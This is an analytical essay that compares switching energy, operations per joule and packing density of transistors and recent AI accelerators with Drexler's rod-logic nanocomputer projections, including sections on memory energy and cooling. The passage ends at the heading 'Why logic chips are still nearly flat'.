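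Published switching energies vary by a factor of a hundred, even for chips of the same period, mostly because authors count different things. The smallest unit they could count is a bare transistor. A small gate, such as an inverter, has at least two, and in a working circuit it also has to charge the inputs of several other gates and the wires leading to them.

The figure for about 1990 has to be an estimate. A transistor gate 1 micrometre long and 3 wide, on 20 nm of insulating oxide, has a capacitance of about 5 femtofarads. At 5 V, CV² is 130,000 aJ, close to the 100,000 aJ implied by Drexler's ratio. The same calculation for the 2001 transistor comes within about 20% of the ITRS figure. Extending the ITRS trend, a 30% reduction each year, backwards from 2001 gives about 17,000 aJ for 1990, which is probably too low because it doesn't account for the years at 5 V.

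A spring 1999 lecture slide from the University of Washington's *Energy efficiency* gave the energy of a 0.25-micrometre inverter as 10⁵ kT per switching event, with a prediction that it would eventually reach 10² kT. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculated the energy of a current gate-all-around transistor from a simulation of its structure.

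| Date and generation | What switches | aJ | Joules | kT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1990, 1 µm, 5 V | Bare transistor | 130,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 31,000,000 | Estimate from dimensions |
| About 1990 | Bare transistor | 17,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4,000,000 | ITRS trend run backwards |
| 2001, 130 nm, 1.2 V | Bare transistor | 347 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 84,000 | ITRS |
| About 2014, 14 nm | Bare transistor | 32 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7,700 | Gurses |
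| 2026, gate-all-around | Bare transistor | 30–50 | 3–5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7,000–12,000 | Mamaluy and colleagues |
| 1997, 250 nm | Small gate | 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 240,000 | Frank and Edwards |
| 1999, 250 nm | Small gate | 410 | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 100,000 | University of Washington |
| 2022, "3 nm" | Small gate | 5 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1,200 | Frank and Edwards |
| 2023 | Gate driving three others | 650 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 160,000 | Gurses |
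| Recent, undated | Gate in a practical circuit, with wires | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 720,000 | Gurses |

The switching energy of a bare transistor fell about 370-fold between 1990 and 2001, or 50-fold if the lower 1990 figure is used. Over the next 25 years it fell only seven- to twelvefold. The table shows no reduction between 2014 and 2026, but that comparison is unreliable because the 14 nm figure is for a transistor of minimum width and the 2026 figure includes stray capacitance.

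Frank and Edwards's 5 aJ looks too low beside these numbers, since a gate can't use less energy than one of its transistors. They seem to count only the transistors' channels. They add that stray capacitance, wires, larger transistors and the inputs of other gates make a working logic node use 30 to 40 times as much energy. That would be 150 to 200 aJ, which is plausible for dense, low-power logic, given Gurses's 650 aJ for a high-performance gate.

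### What became of the 1999 prediction

The lecturer expected a thousandfold reduction, from 10⁵ kT to 10² kT. A bare transistor now takes about 10⁴ kT to switch, a reduction of one order of magnitude out of the expected three. If only channels are counted, as Frank and Edwards appear to do, the reduction is nearly two orders of magnitude. But 10² kT is at least ten times lower than any figure in the table, and is roughly the minimum Mamaluy and colleagues give for reliable switching.

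One reason listed on the slide for the high energy was the large number of electrons under the gate. The energy CV² is the charge moved multiplied by the voltage, so the number of electrons can be calculated from the energy and the voltage. The 1990 transistor moved about 160,000 electrons through 5 V, using 190 kT per electron. The simulated transistor, with a capacitance of 64 × 10⁻¹⁸ farad, moves about 280 electrons through 0.7 V, using 27 kT per electron. Almost all further reduction has to come from moving fewer electrons, and at 0.7 V an energy of 10² kT would be enough to move only four.

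The prediction looks even worse when wiring is included. Ho and colleagues give the capacitance of on-chip wiring as about 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, and it hardly changes as wires get thinner. One micrometre of wire at 0.7 V therefore uses about 100 aJ per cycle, two or three times as much as the transistor. Short wires inside a gate shrink along with it, but connections between distant parts of a chip do not, and chips now have many more of them.

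Estimates for a gate with its wires differ widely. *RENESIS* (2026), on the design of low-energy circuits, puts CMOS switching about six orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit, or about 2,900 aJ, which is close to Gurses's figure of 3,000 aJ. An earlier review, *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (2016), suggested that logic with local wiring and leakage might level off near 100 aJ per bit. The higher figures seem the better guide to fast processors, because they agree with the energy used in real arithmetic. Gurses gives the energy of a 32-bit addition as about 3,000 aJ per bit at 45 nm and 900 aJ per bit at 7 nm. The energy thus fell by a factor of a little over three in five generations, while Dennard scaling would have reduced it by a factor of about 150.

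### How many of the nine orders of magnitude transistors have captured

The fairest comparison is between bare transistors, whose switching energy has fallen from Drexler's implied 100,000 aJ to today's 30–50 aJ. That is a 2,000- to 3,300-fold improvement, or 3.3 to 3.5 orders of magnitude. The improvement is 2.5 orders of magnitude if switching energy fell from 17,000 aJ to 50 aJ, and 4.4 if it fell from 130,000 aJ to Frank and Edwards's 5 aJ.

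The energy of a loaded gate has fallen by a similar factor. To drive three others, a CMOS gate has to charge at least six transistor gates, which at 1990 dimensions would have taken about 780,000 aJ, excluding wiring. The 2023 figure of 650 aJ is 1,200 times lower, a gain of 3.1 orders of magnitude. A bare transistor of 1990 isn't comparable with a fully wired gate of today, so the difference of 1.5 orders of magnitude between them understates the gain.

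The best estimate is that the energy of a transistor switch has fallen by about 3.5 of the nine orders of magnitude, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4. A bare transistor still uses 300,000 to 500,000 times the 0.1 zJ per interlock in Drexler's thesis. For a gate that drives three others, the gap is nearly seven orders of magnitude. The gate may be the better comparison because a rod carries its own signal to as many as 16 interlocks, so the interlock figure includes the energy used for wiring inside the processor.

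The industry's progress looks much more modest when measured against the experimental transistors of 1991. Drexler's ratio of a million implied that those devices used about 100 aJ, with a switching time of 10 picoseconds. The 2001 forecast was that production transistors would reach 99 aJ by 2004, with an intrinsic delay of about 1 picosecond. Today's production transistors use a third to a half as much energy as the 1991 laboratory devices, a gain of less than half an order of magnitude. A gate driving three others still uses several times more than 100 aJ. Most of the improvement since 1991 has therefore come from bringing mass-produced transistors down to an energy that single laboratory devices had already reached.

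Whole computers have improved more in energy efficiency than their switches have. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red and Frontier, the supercomputers that led the world ranking in 1997 and 2022. Calculations per joule rose about 41,600-fold between the two. They attribute a factor of 200 to the gates, whose energy fell from 1,000 aJ to 5 aJ, and the remaining factor of 208 to the design of the machines. This split depends heavily on the 5 aJ figure. If that figure were 30 to 50 aJ, the switches would account for a factor of only 20 to 33, and the design for well over 1,000.

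## What AI accelerators deliver per joule

The leading AI accelerators of late 2026 perform 11 to 15 trillion FP4 operations per joule at their rated peak, or about 65,000 to 90,000 aJ per operation. A bare transistor of the same period uses 30 to 50 aJ per switch, so one operation uses as much energy as 1,300 to 3,000 transistor switches, although much of that energy goes into wires and memory. Drexler's projection of 10¹⁶ instructions per joule is about three orders of magnitude higher than the accelerators' rate. The gap grows to between five and a half and nearly seven orders after adjusting for the larger amount of hardware that works on an instruction than on an FP4 operation.

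### How many switches make one operation

A chip multiplies binary numbers much as people multiply decimal numbers on paper, multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other and adding the results in columns. Multiplying two single bits takes one AND gate. For two 4-bit whole numbers, Ho and colleagues count 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add three bits each) and 4 half adders (which add two). These use 6, 28 and 12 transistors each, respectively, for a total of 368. They round this down to 300 because a circuit designed as a whole usually needs slightly fewer transistors.

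Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a typical clock cycle, which gives a minimum of about 30 switches per operation. Ho and colleagues' upper figure of 3,000 assumes that nearly all the transistors switch and that control logic and other overheads multiply the transistor count by ten.

The multiplier inside an FP4 unit can be smaller than this one because an FP4 number has only one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. But the products go into a running total that needs many more bits than the inputs, and the adder may well use more energy than the multiplier.

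Real chips contain far more transistors than the arithmetic needs. NVIDIA's H100, which runs at 1.83 GHz, has 80 billion transistors, or 148,000 for each FP16 operation it completes in a clock cycle. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of those, about 50,000, serve FP16 arithmetic. A 16-bit multiplier alone would need about 4,800, roughly a tenth as many.

AMD's Instinct MI455X accelerator, launched in July 2026, has 320 billion transistors and a peak clock of 2.4 GHz. The same division gives about 153,000 transistors per FP16 operation, almost the same as for the H100 of 2022, and 19,000 per FP4 operation.

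### Short numbers, shared control and matrix units

Halving the number of bits in each number cuts a multiplier to about a quarter of its size, because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. It also halves the number of bits that the wires carry. In practice, the gain from FP8 to FP4 is usually a doubling. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that FP4 doubles the throughput of the matrix units in Google's newest accelerators. One likely reason throughput doesn't quadruple is that adders and wires shrink only in proportion to the number of bits.

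FP4's 16 bit patterns are too few to represent both very large and very small values, so FP4 formats give each block of 16 or 32 numbers a common scale factor. AMD credits this scaling with making it practical to train models in FP4. The scale factor adds only a little storage and arithmetic per number because the whole block shares it.

An accelerator also needs less control logic because each instruction does more arithmetic. The MI455X applies one ordinary instruction to 32 sets of numbers, and its matrix instructions do far more. At its peak rate, each of the chip's 256 processing blocks completes 65,536 FP4 operations per clock cycle.

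A matrix unit is a grid of multipliers and adders that computes the product of two matrices, or tables of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications but only 2n² input numbers, so each input is used in n multiplications. The unit can load a number once and pass it along a row or column of the grid, while an ordinary processor might fetch it again for each use. On the MI455X, the matrix units do FP16 arithmetic 16 times faster than the vector units, which work through lists of numbers element by element.

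This specialisation improves efficiency because neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Mamaluy and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model whose layers work on lists of 12,288 numbers. The amount of computation in the matrix multiplications grows with the square of that length, whereas in most other steps it grows only in proportion to the length. A chip built this way is much less useful for programs that are not mostly matrix arithmetic, which matters when comparing it with Drexler's general-purpose processor.

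### Rated throughput and power

Chip makers publish two kinds of peak throughput. A dense figure counts every operation in a matrix product. A sparse figure is for matrices with zeros in a pattern that lets the chip skip them, but it includes the skipped operations in the count. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion FLOPs a second) in FP16 with sparsity, and the dense rate is half that. For its 2026 accelerator, Rubin, NVIDIA lists 50 petaFLOPS (50 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second) of sparse FP4 and 35 of dense. Only dense figures are safe for comparing chips. Dense figures count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

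Power is harder to establish. NVIDIA's specification page for Rubin lists no wattage for a single chip, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts it at 2.3 kW, up from an earlier 1.8 kW. For a rack of 72 Rubin chips, NVIDIA gives a thermal design power of 227 kW at the highest setting. That is 3.15 kW per accelerator, which is higher than the single-chip figure because the rack also contains general-purpose processors and network equipment. Thermal design power is a planning figure for cooling and wiring, and real workloads may draw less.

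AMD has not disclosed the power of the MI455X. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) reports that a rack of 72 consumes more than 245 kW and that each chip probably draws more than 2 kW. Microsoft's *Maia 200* reports that the accelerator of that name stays within 750 W, but a comparison in heise online's *Microsoft Azure* estimates its power at 880 W. The comparison also includes estimates for Amazon's Trainium 3 and for Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU (tensor processing unit).

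Dividing each dense rate by the power gives operations per joule:

| Accelerator | Power | FP16, petaFLOPS | FP8, petaFLOPS | FP4, petaFLOPS | FP16 per joule | FP8 per joule | FP4 per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 700 W | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹² | none |
| NVIDIA Rubin, chip | 2.3 kW (reported) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 1.7 × 10¹² | 7.6 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
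| NVIDIA Rubin, rack of 72 | 227 kW | 288 | 1,260 | 2,520 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 5.6 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| AMD MI455X, rack of 72 | 245 kW or more (reported) | 362 | 1,449 | 2,900 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 5.9 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 W | 1.27 | 5.07 | 10.1 | 1.7 × 10¹² | 6.8 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Google Ironwood | 1 kW (estimated) | 2.31 | 4.61 | none | 2.3 × 10¹² | 4.6 × 10¹² | none |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 700 W (estimated) | 0.67 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 1.0 × 10¹² | 3.6 × 10¹² | 3.6 × 10¹² |

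The two eighth-generation TPUs are missing from the table because Google has published no wattage for them. Gupta and Mugazambi give peak FP4 rates of 12.6 petaFLOPS for the training version and 10.1 for the inference version, and they report up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. If that doubling applies to peak rates, the new TPUs would reach about 9 × 10¹² operations per joule. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* listed both as coming soon.

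Operations per joule rose about elevenfold from the H100 in FP16 to Rubin in FP4, nearly all of it from using shorter numbers. Based on rated power, Rubin is only about 20% more efficient than the H100 when both run FP16, and 2.7 times as efficient when both run FP8. The research firm SemiAnalysis found a similar pattern between the previous NVIDIA generation and Rubin, with dense FP4 and FP8 rates rising about 3.5-fold and FP16 rates only about 1.6-fold. The small FP16 efficiency gain may partly result from using rated power, since a chip running FP16 leaves much of its low-precision circuitry idle and may draw less than its rating.

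Trainium 3 runs no faster in FP4 than in FP8, although FP4 still saves memory. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimated that chips could then do about 10¹³ FLOPs per joule. No chip in the table reaches that figure in FP8, so the estimate holds only for the shortest number formats.

NVIDIA also advertises a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips and 1.4 × 10²¹ dense FP4 operations a second, or 1.4 × 10¹³ per joule. This is more per joule than one of the site's racks delivers, because the site has only 2.5 kW for each accelerator, less than the 3.15 kW in the rack's rating. NVIDIA's software shifts power between racks on the assumption that they won't all need their maximum at once. The advertised total is the sum of the peak rates of all 40,000 chips, which probably could not all run at that rate on 100 MW, so the rack is the better basis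 for comparison.

### Why moving data can cost more than arithmetic

An accelerator keeps most of its numbers in DRAM, separate memory chips mounted beside the processor. Reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules (pJ), or 5 million attojoules, according to Ho and colleagues. Sending a bit to another chip takes 1 to 10 pJ, and sending it across a single chip takes about 0.6 pJ.

Reading a 4-bit number from DRAM therefore takes about 20 pJ, which is 220 to 300 times the energy of an FP4 operation on Rubin. Carrying the number across the chip takes about 2.4 pJ, as much as roughly 30 of those operations. The wire accounts for this energy. At about 100 aJ per micrometre, 0.6 pJ per bit corresponds to about 6 mm of wire, a plausible distance on a large chip.

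Reading from memory takes up a good part of a chip's power even when the chip reuses its data well. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, which at 5 pJ per bit takes 134 W, nearly a fifth of its 700 W. Rubin can read 19.2 terabytes a second, which would take about 770 W, or a third of its 2.3 kW. Newer memory may need somewhat less than 5 pJ per bit, so the figure for Rubin could be too high.

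Ho and colleagues give a figure of about 0.15 pJ for an FP16 operation, whereas the whole H100 uses 0.7 pJ per operation at its peak rate. On these rough figures, arithmetic takes only about a fifth of the energy, and reading DRAM takes about another fifth. Most of the rest must go into on-chip wires and storage, the clock, control logic and leakage.

Designers respond by keeping numbers close to where the chip will use them. AMD increased the MI455X's shared on-chip memory sixfold, to 192 megabytes, and lets a single read from memory supply several processing blocks. Google tripled the on-chip memory of its TPU for running trained models, to 384 megabytes, to hold more of a conversation's stored context on the chip. FP4 also helps, because each number read from memory has fewer bits.

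### Peak and achieved throughput

A chip reaches its peak rate only when every arithmetic unit has work in every cycle. Training comes closest to this, because it processes large batches of text and can reuse each number many times. Meta reported that the H100s on which it trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 achieved 38% to 43% of their peak 16-bit rate. If the chips drew their full rated power, they performed about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² at the peak rate.

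Running a trained language model can be much less efficient. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the model's active parameters from memory. If the chip serves a single user, it performs only one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it reads.

Rubin's memory can deliver 3.8 × 10¹³ four-bit numbers a second. If the chip performs two operations on each number, it can do at most 7.7 × 10¹³ operations a second, about 0.2% of its rated 35 petaFLOPS. In that case, the energy used by memory alone would limit the chip to about 10¹¹ operations per joule, one hundredth of the figures in the table.

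Operators avoid most of this loss by answering many users at once, so each parameter read from memory serves all of them. Rubin would need about 450 simultaneous conversations to keep its arithmetic units busy. In practice it would need more, because the chip also has to read each conversation's own stored context.

NVIDIA projects that Rubin racks will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation. Each chip's peak FP4 rate rose only about 3.5-fold, and its power use also rose, so the rest of the gain, a factor of nearly three or more, must come from faster memory, better networking and fuller use of the arithmetic units. The tenfold figure is the manufacturer's projection for one favourable model, but it shows that peak operations per joule track useful output only loosely.

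Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that current accelerators use 10 to 100 pJ per operation for the whole system, far above the 0.07 to 0.7 pJ implied by peak FP4 and FP16 rates. Precision and utilisation could account for the difference. Even at its peak rate of 67 teraFLOPS in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 drawing 700 W uses about 10 pJ per operation. Mamaluy and colleagues add that cooling, power conversion and idle equipment multiply the total by a further 1.1 to 1.5.

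### Comparing an instruction with an operation

Drexler's thesis projects 10¹⁶ instructions per joule for rod logic. A Rubin rack, which has the best current chips, delivers 1.1 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, about 900 times fewer if one instruction counts as one operation.

Treating an FP4 operation as equal to one of Drexler's instructions greatly overstates the chips' relative efficiency. Drexler's processor has a million interlocks, and its energy per instruction covers a full cycle of all of them. An FP4 operation needs only a tiny fraction of that hardware. A fairer comparison would count the FP4 operations the same interlocks could perform if arranged as an accelerator.

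Drexler did not design such a machine, but combining the processor's energy figures with Ho and colleagues' gate count gives a rough estimate. The complete processor, including its registers and drive, uses 0.06 to 0.1 zJ per interlock cycle. An interlock does roughly the job of a transistor, so a bare 4-bit multiplier would need about 300 interlocks, and one with a tenfold overhead about 3,000. The 300 can't be reduced to 30, as it can for transistors, because the energy per interlock cycle is already averaged over all the interlocks, including those whose rods stay still.

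| | Favourable to rod logic | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock cycles per FP4 operation | 300 | 3,000 |
| Energy per interlock cycle | 0.06 zJ | 0.1 zJ |
| Energy per FP4 operation | 18 zJ | 300 zJ |
| FP4 operations per joule | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Advantage over a chip at 10¹³ per joule | 5.6 million | 330,000 |

The gap is then five and a half to nearly seven orders of magnitude. The favourable case looks too optimistic, because 18 zJ can erase only about six bits at room temperature. The machine would have to keep almost all its intermediate results in reversible form and use almost no energy for control.

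Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic provides another check, because a 32-bit operation is closer to what a general-purpose instruction does. The H100 performs about 10¹¹ of these operations per joule. Rubin's rated 130 teraFLOPS works out to about 6 × 10¹⁰ per joule, though the real figure is probably better because its matrix units would be idle. Drexler's 10¹⁶ is five orders of magnitude higher. This comparison doesn't depend on an assumption about interlocks per operation, and its result is near the lower end of the range in the table. The best estimate for the logic alone therefore seems to be a gap of five to six orders, if Drexler's energy figures are right. If friction is 100 to 1,000 times higher than Drexler calculated, as critics argue, the gap shrinks by two to three orders.

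### What the comparison leaves out

The biggest omission from Drexler's figure is the energy used by memory, whereas the chips' power ratings include DRAM. At its peak rate, Rubin performs about 900 operations for each 4-bit number it reads, so the 20 pJ needed for the read adds about 22,000 aJ per operation. A rod-logic accelerator with the same kind of memory and the same amount of reuse could perform at most about 4.6 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only three times as many as the Rubin chip, however little energy its logic used.

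To keep its advantage, rod logic would need mechanical memory and wiring as well. A crude estimate suggests that the wiring might use little enough energy to preserve that advantage. At the density of Drexler's processor, an array with as many interlocks as the MI455X has transistors would be a cube about 27 micrometres across. Relaying a bit from one side to the other would take a chain of about 415 rods, each 66 nm long. At 2 zJ per rod, the chain would lose about 830 zJ per bit, or 3,300 zJ for a 4-bit number.

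That is 11 to 180 times the energy of one FP4 operation in the same machine, compared with about 30 times for a signal crossing an electronic chip. Data movement would therefore be about as large a problem for rod logic as it is for chips, and the solution would also be to use each number many times before fetching another. A machine that reused numbers as well as current accelerators do would keep most of its advantage for data within the cube. The estimate doesn't cover main memory, which would have to hold hundreds of gigabytes and would be much larger than the cube.

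The chip figures are peak rates, however, and at 40% utilisation the factor by which the chips are behind would be two and a half times as large. Nobody knows what utilisation a rod-logic accelerator would achieve, and its slow signals could make it lower than the chips', so it seems reasonable to leave utilisation out on both sides.

### Drexler's 100 W desktop machine

In the 1991 thesis, Drexler forecast a desktop computer that would draw 100 W and have more than 10⁹ times the computing power of a 1990 mainframe. At 100 nW per processor, 100 W would run a billion processors, each executing 1,000 million instructions a second. A large IBM mainframe of 1990 executed roughly 100 to 250 million instructions a second, so each of the billion processors would have been faster than the mainframe.

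The total would be 10¹⁸ instructions a second, equivalent to four to ten billion mainframes. This holds only for work that divides into a billion parallel parts, but AI accelerators also depend on parallel work.

A Rubin rack's efficiency shows what current technology could do with 100 W, although nobody sells a 100 W computer that efficient. The results below assume that the mainframe runs 100 million instructions a second, and they count one operation as one instruction.

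| Type of operation | Operations a second on 100 W | Multiple of the mainframe | Shortfall from 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, Rubin rack | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 11 million | 90-fold |
| FP16, Rubin rack | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 million | 800-fold |
| 32-bit, H100 | 10¹³ | 100,000 | 10,000-fold |

If we assumed a mainframe ran 250 million instructions a second, the shortfalls would be two and a half times larger. The 32-bit row is the fairest comparison, because mainframes of the time worked mainly on 32-bit numbers. By that measure, conventional chips have fallen about four orders of magnitude short of the forecast. For neural networks that tolerate 4-bit arithmetic, the shortfall is about two orders of magnitude.

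One Rubin rack is rated at 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FP4 operations a second. If those count as instructions, that is two and a half times the rate Drexler expected from a desktop machine, but the rack needs 227 kW and liquid cooling.

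## Operations per litre and per kilogram

How much computing fits into a given space depends on how much work a machine gets from each joule and on how fast its cooling can carry the heat away:

operations per second per litre = operations per joule × watts per litre

The same identity holds for mass, with watts per kilogram in place of watts per litre. If two machines run at the same watts per litre, the one that does a million times as many operations per joule also does a million times as many operations per second per litre, whatever the size of its parts. Smaller parts help only while the cooling can remove the heat they produce, and rod logic would reach that limit long before its parts filled the space.

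### What a solid block of rod logic would do

Drexler's processor is a cube 400 nm on a side, with a volume of 6.4 × 10⁻²⁰ cubic metres. Freitas gives its mass as about 10⁻¹⁶ kg, which makes it a little under half as dense as solid diamond. It draws 60 nW, or 9.4 × 10¹¹ watts per cubic metre. Its billion instructions a second work out to 1.6 × 10²⁸ per cubic metre and about 10²⁵ per kilogram.

One processor would be easy to cool. A single layer of them, packed side by side, would give off about 38 W per square centimetre, less than half the figure for an H100. Thicker blocks would be harder to cool, because the heat produced grows with volume but has to leave through the surface. A solid cubic centimetre of processors would produce nearly a megawatt, and a solid litre nearly a gigawatt, about the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor. At that power density, a block of solid diamond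 would warm by 100 °C in about 0.2 milliseconds, based on the heat capacity Freitas lists.

*Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers* (Frank and Knight, 1997) calculates how heat removal limits large machines. If every operation releases a fixed amount of heat, the total number of operations per second can grow only in proportion to surface area. A cube ten times wider has 1,000 times the volume but can perform only 100 times as many operations per second. Devices that lose less energy when run more slowly do somewhat better, because they can be slowed down as the machine grows. Their total rate rises with the width to the power 2.5, or about 316-fold for the wider cube. Rod logic would probably fall between these two cases, since its registers release a fixed minimum of heat for every bit they erase. In all these cases, instructions per litre fall as the machine gets bigger, so the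 figure of 10²⁸ per cubic metre applies only to a single processor or a very thin film.

### How Drexler proposed to cool it

In the 1991 thesis, Drexler assumed that water could remove about 1,000 W from a cubic centimetre. That is enough cooling for 10¹⁰ processors at 100 nW each, which together would execute 10¹⁹ instructions a second, one per cycle. The processors would fill less than a thousandth of that volume. Drexler's 100 W desktop machine would need a tenth of a cubic centimetre for its processors and their coolant.

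*Nanosystems* describes a more ambitious scheme, in which coolant channels branch into narrower and narrower ones, like blood vessels, until every part of the machine is close to moving coolant. Heat then crosses only a short distance of solid material, while the coolant travels mostly through wide channels, where it meets little resistance. The channels follow Murray's law, a rule for blood vessels under which the cube of a channel's radius equals the sum of the cubes of its branches' radii. When a channel divides into two equal branches, each has 79% of the original radius. These proportions keep down the pumping power for a given volume of channels.

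The coolant would be a slurry of tiny capsules of ice in a light hydrocarbon. Ice absorbs 306 joules per cubic centimetre as it melts, whereas water absorbs only 42 when it warms by 10 °C. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) describes a slurry that is 40% capsules by volume, uses pentane as the carrier, and absorbs 120 joules per cubic centimetre. This slurry is 3.6 times as viscous as pentane alone, which makes it about as runny as water.

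Sources disagree about how much computing this would allow. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the field, reproduces the list of capabilities at the start of the book, which includes cooling for "cubic-centimeter, ~10^5 W systems", computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, and compact parallel computers of 10¹⁵ MIPS. Multiplying the first two figures gives 10²¹ instructions per second, which matches the book's total of 10¹⁵ MIPS.

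The publisher's blurb, which AbeBooks reprints, gives a figure of 10²⁰. That would fit a heat load of 10 kW, and Frank and Knight cite a page of the book for a cooling system that removes at least 10 kW per square centimetre from a layer up to 1 cm thick. The blurb may give the more cautious number.

*NASA applications of molecular nanotechnology* (Globus, Bailey and colleagues, 1998) credits a desktop rod-logic computer with 10¹⁸ MIPS, a thousand times the book's total. Such a machine would draw 100 megawatts. The paper also describes the computer as about a million times more powerful than the largest supercomputer of autumn 1997, which performed a little over 10¹² operations a second. A million times that is 10¹⁸ instructions a second, which matches the thesis's 100 W desktop machine, so "MIPS" is almost certainly a slip for instructions per second.

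| Rod logic in one cubic centimetre | Heat | Instructions a second |
|---|---|---|
| Solid block, no room for coolant | 940 kW | 1.6 × 10²² |
| *Nanosystems*, list of capabilities | 100 kW | 10²¹ |
| Publisher's blurb | 10 kW (inferred) | 10²⁰ |
| 1991 thesis, water cooling | 1 kW | 10¹⁹ |

The book's total looks optimistic even for one cubic centimetre. Removing 100 kW would require 830 cubic centimetres of slurry to flow through the cube every second. If the slurry could enter across one whole face, it would have to move at about 8 metres a second, and it would have to move faster in real channels, which would take up only part of the face. A litre at the same heat density would need ten times that speed, so multiplying the book's figure by 1,000 to get a value per litre isn't safe.

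The thesis's figure scales up better. A litre at 1,000 W per cubic centimetre would produce a megawatt of heat, which water could remove by flowing through one face at about 2.4 metres a second and warming by 10 °C. The machine would then execute 10²² instructions a second per litre. Most of its mass would be coolant and housing, so at an assumed 1.5 kg per litre it would execute about 7 × 10²¹ instructions a second per kilogram, roughly 1/1,500 of the figure for the bare processors.

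### What engineers have managed to cool

Measured cooling has reached the heat flux in Drexler's thesis, though only for flat chips. Purdue University (2017) reported on cooling channels built into the chip. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had required the channels to remove 1,000 W per square centimetre. That is more than ten times the heat flux in conventional high-performance computers, and the same as Drexler's water-cooled cubic centimetre would give off if all its heat left through one face.

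The Purdue design, like Drexler's, divides the coolant flow in stages. Its channels are only 10 to 15 micrometres wide, about a tenth of the usual width, and forcing enough liquid through long channels that narrow is difficult. According to Purdue University, the team so used many short parallel channels fed by a "hierarchical" manifold. But a chip is less than a millimetre thick, and nobody has built a branching network that cools a block of working logic a centimetre thick.

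Boiling offers more room for improvement. According to Freitas, water absorbs 2,170 joules per cubic centimetre when it boils, about 50 times what it absorbs in warming by 10 °C. But steam tends to obstruct the narrow channels. 3DTested's *New chip cooling technique is 7X more more effective than standard approaches* describes a design in which the shape of the channels and the distribution of the coolant keep both water and steam moving. The design removed 100,000 watts of heat for each watt of pumping power, about ten times the ratio that water can reach without boiling. That ratio measures pumping efficiency, and a high value does not by itself mean that the cooler can handle a denser chip.

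Products run far below these limits. Frank and Knight wrote in 1997 that ordinary processors rarely gave off more than 100 W per square centimetre. An H100 gives off 700 W, which is 86 W per square centimetre over its chip's 8.1 square centimetres. The figure for the chip alone is lower, because part of that heat comes from the memory beside it. Chips have become much larger and more efficient since 1997, but the heat leaving each square centimetre has hardly changed.

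### Footprints and the claim of 10¹¹

In 1991 a transistor covered about a million square nanometres. On the H100 the average is about 10,000, the area of the chip divided by its 80 billion transistors. An interlock would cover 4 square nanometres, because knobs would be spaced 2 nm apart along rods that cross at right angles.

These figures understate how much denser chips have become. A million square nanometres covers little more than the transistor itself, while the H100 figure also includes a share of everything else on the chip. Intel's 486 processor of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors on about 165 square millimetres, or 140 million square nanometres for each. By that measure, the area per transistor has shrunk about 14,000-fold rather than a hundredfold. Much of the extra gain came from adding layers of metal wiring. Chips of the 486's time had only two or three, so designers had to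 leave a lot of space between transistors, while current chips have more than a dozen.

Drexler claimed that rod logic would be more than 10¹¹ times as dense as the electronics of 1991. A transistor of one square micrometre has 250,000 times the footprint of a rod-logic interlock, so the rest of the ratio has to come from depth. Freitas gives the volume of an interlock as 16 cubic nanometres, which makes it only about 4 nm deep. To reach 10¹¹, we would have to count 1.6 mm of depth, more than the thickness of a silicon chip, as part of the transistor.

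The claim holds up better for whole chips. If the 486's silicon was half a millimetre thick, each transistor accounted for 7 × 10¹³ cubic nanometres. Drexler's processor, including its registers and drive, takes up 64 cubic nanometres per interlock, a trillionth as much. The claim was therefore fair, even cautious, for products of the day, if the silicon beneath the transistors counts as part of the device.

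For the H100, with silicon about 0.78 mm thick, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.2 × 10⁸. Conventional chips have therefore closed roughly four of the twelve orders of magnitude in packing density. Rintamaki gets a much smaller gap by modelling a current logic gate as a cube 24 nm on a side, and concludes that Drexler's gates would be one to two orders of magnitude smaller, but the volumes given, 1.4 × 10⁻²³ and 10⁻²⁶ cubic metres, differ by three orders. A 24 nm cube is also too small to hold one transistor, since the gates in that generation are 48 nm apart.

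Heat would prevent most of the remaining advantage in packing from being used. The water-cooled cubic centimetre described in the thesis would contain 10¹⁶ interlocks. A cubic centimetre of H100 silicon contains about 1.3 × 10¹¹ transistors, so the usable advantage is a factor of about 80,000.

### Why logic chips are still nearly flat

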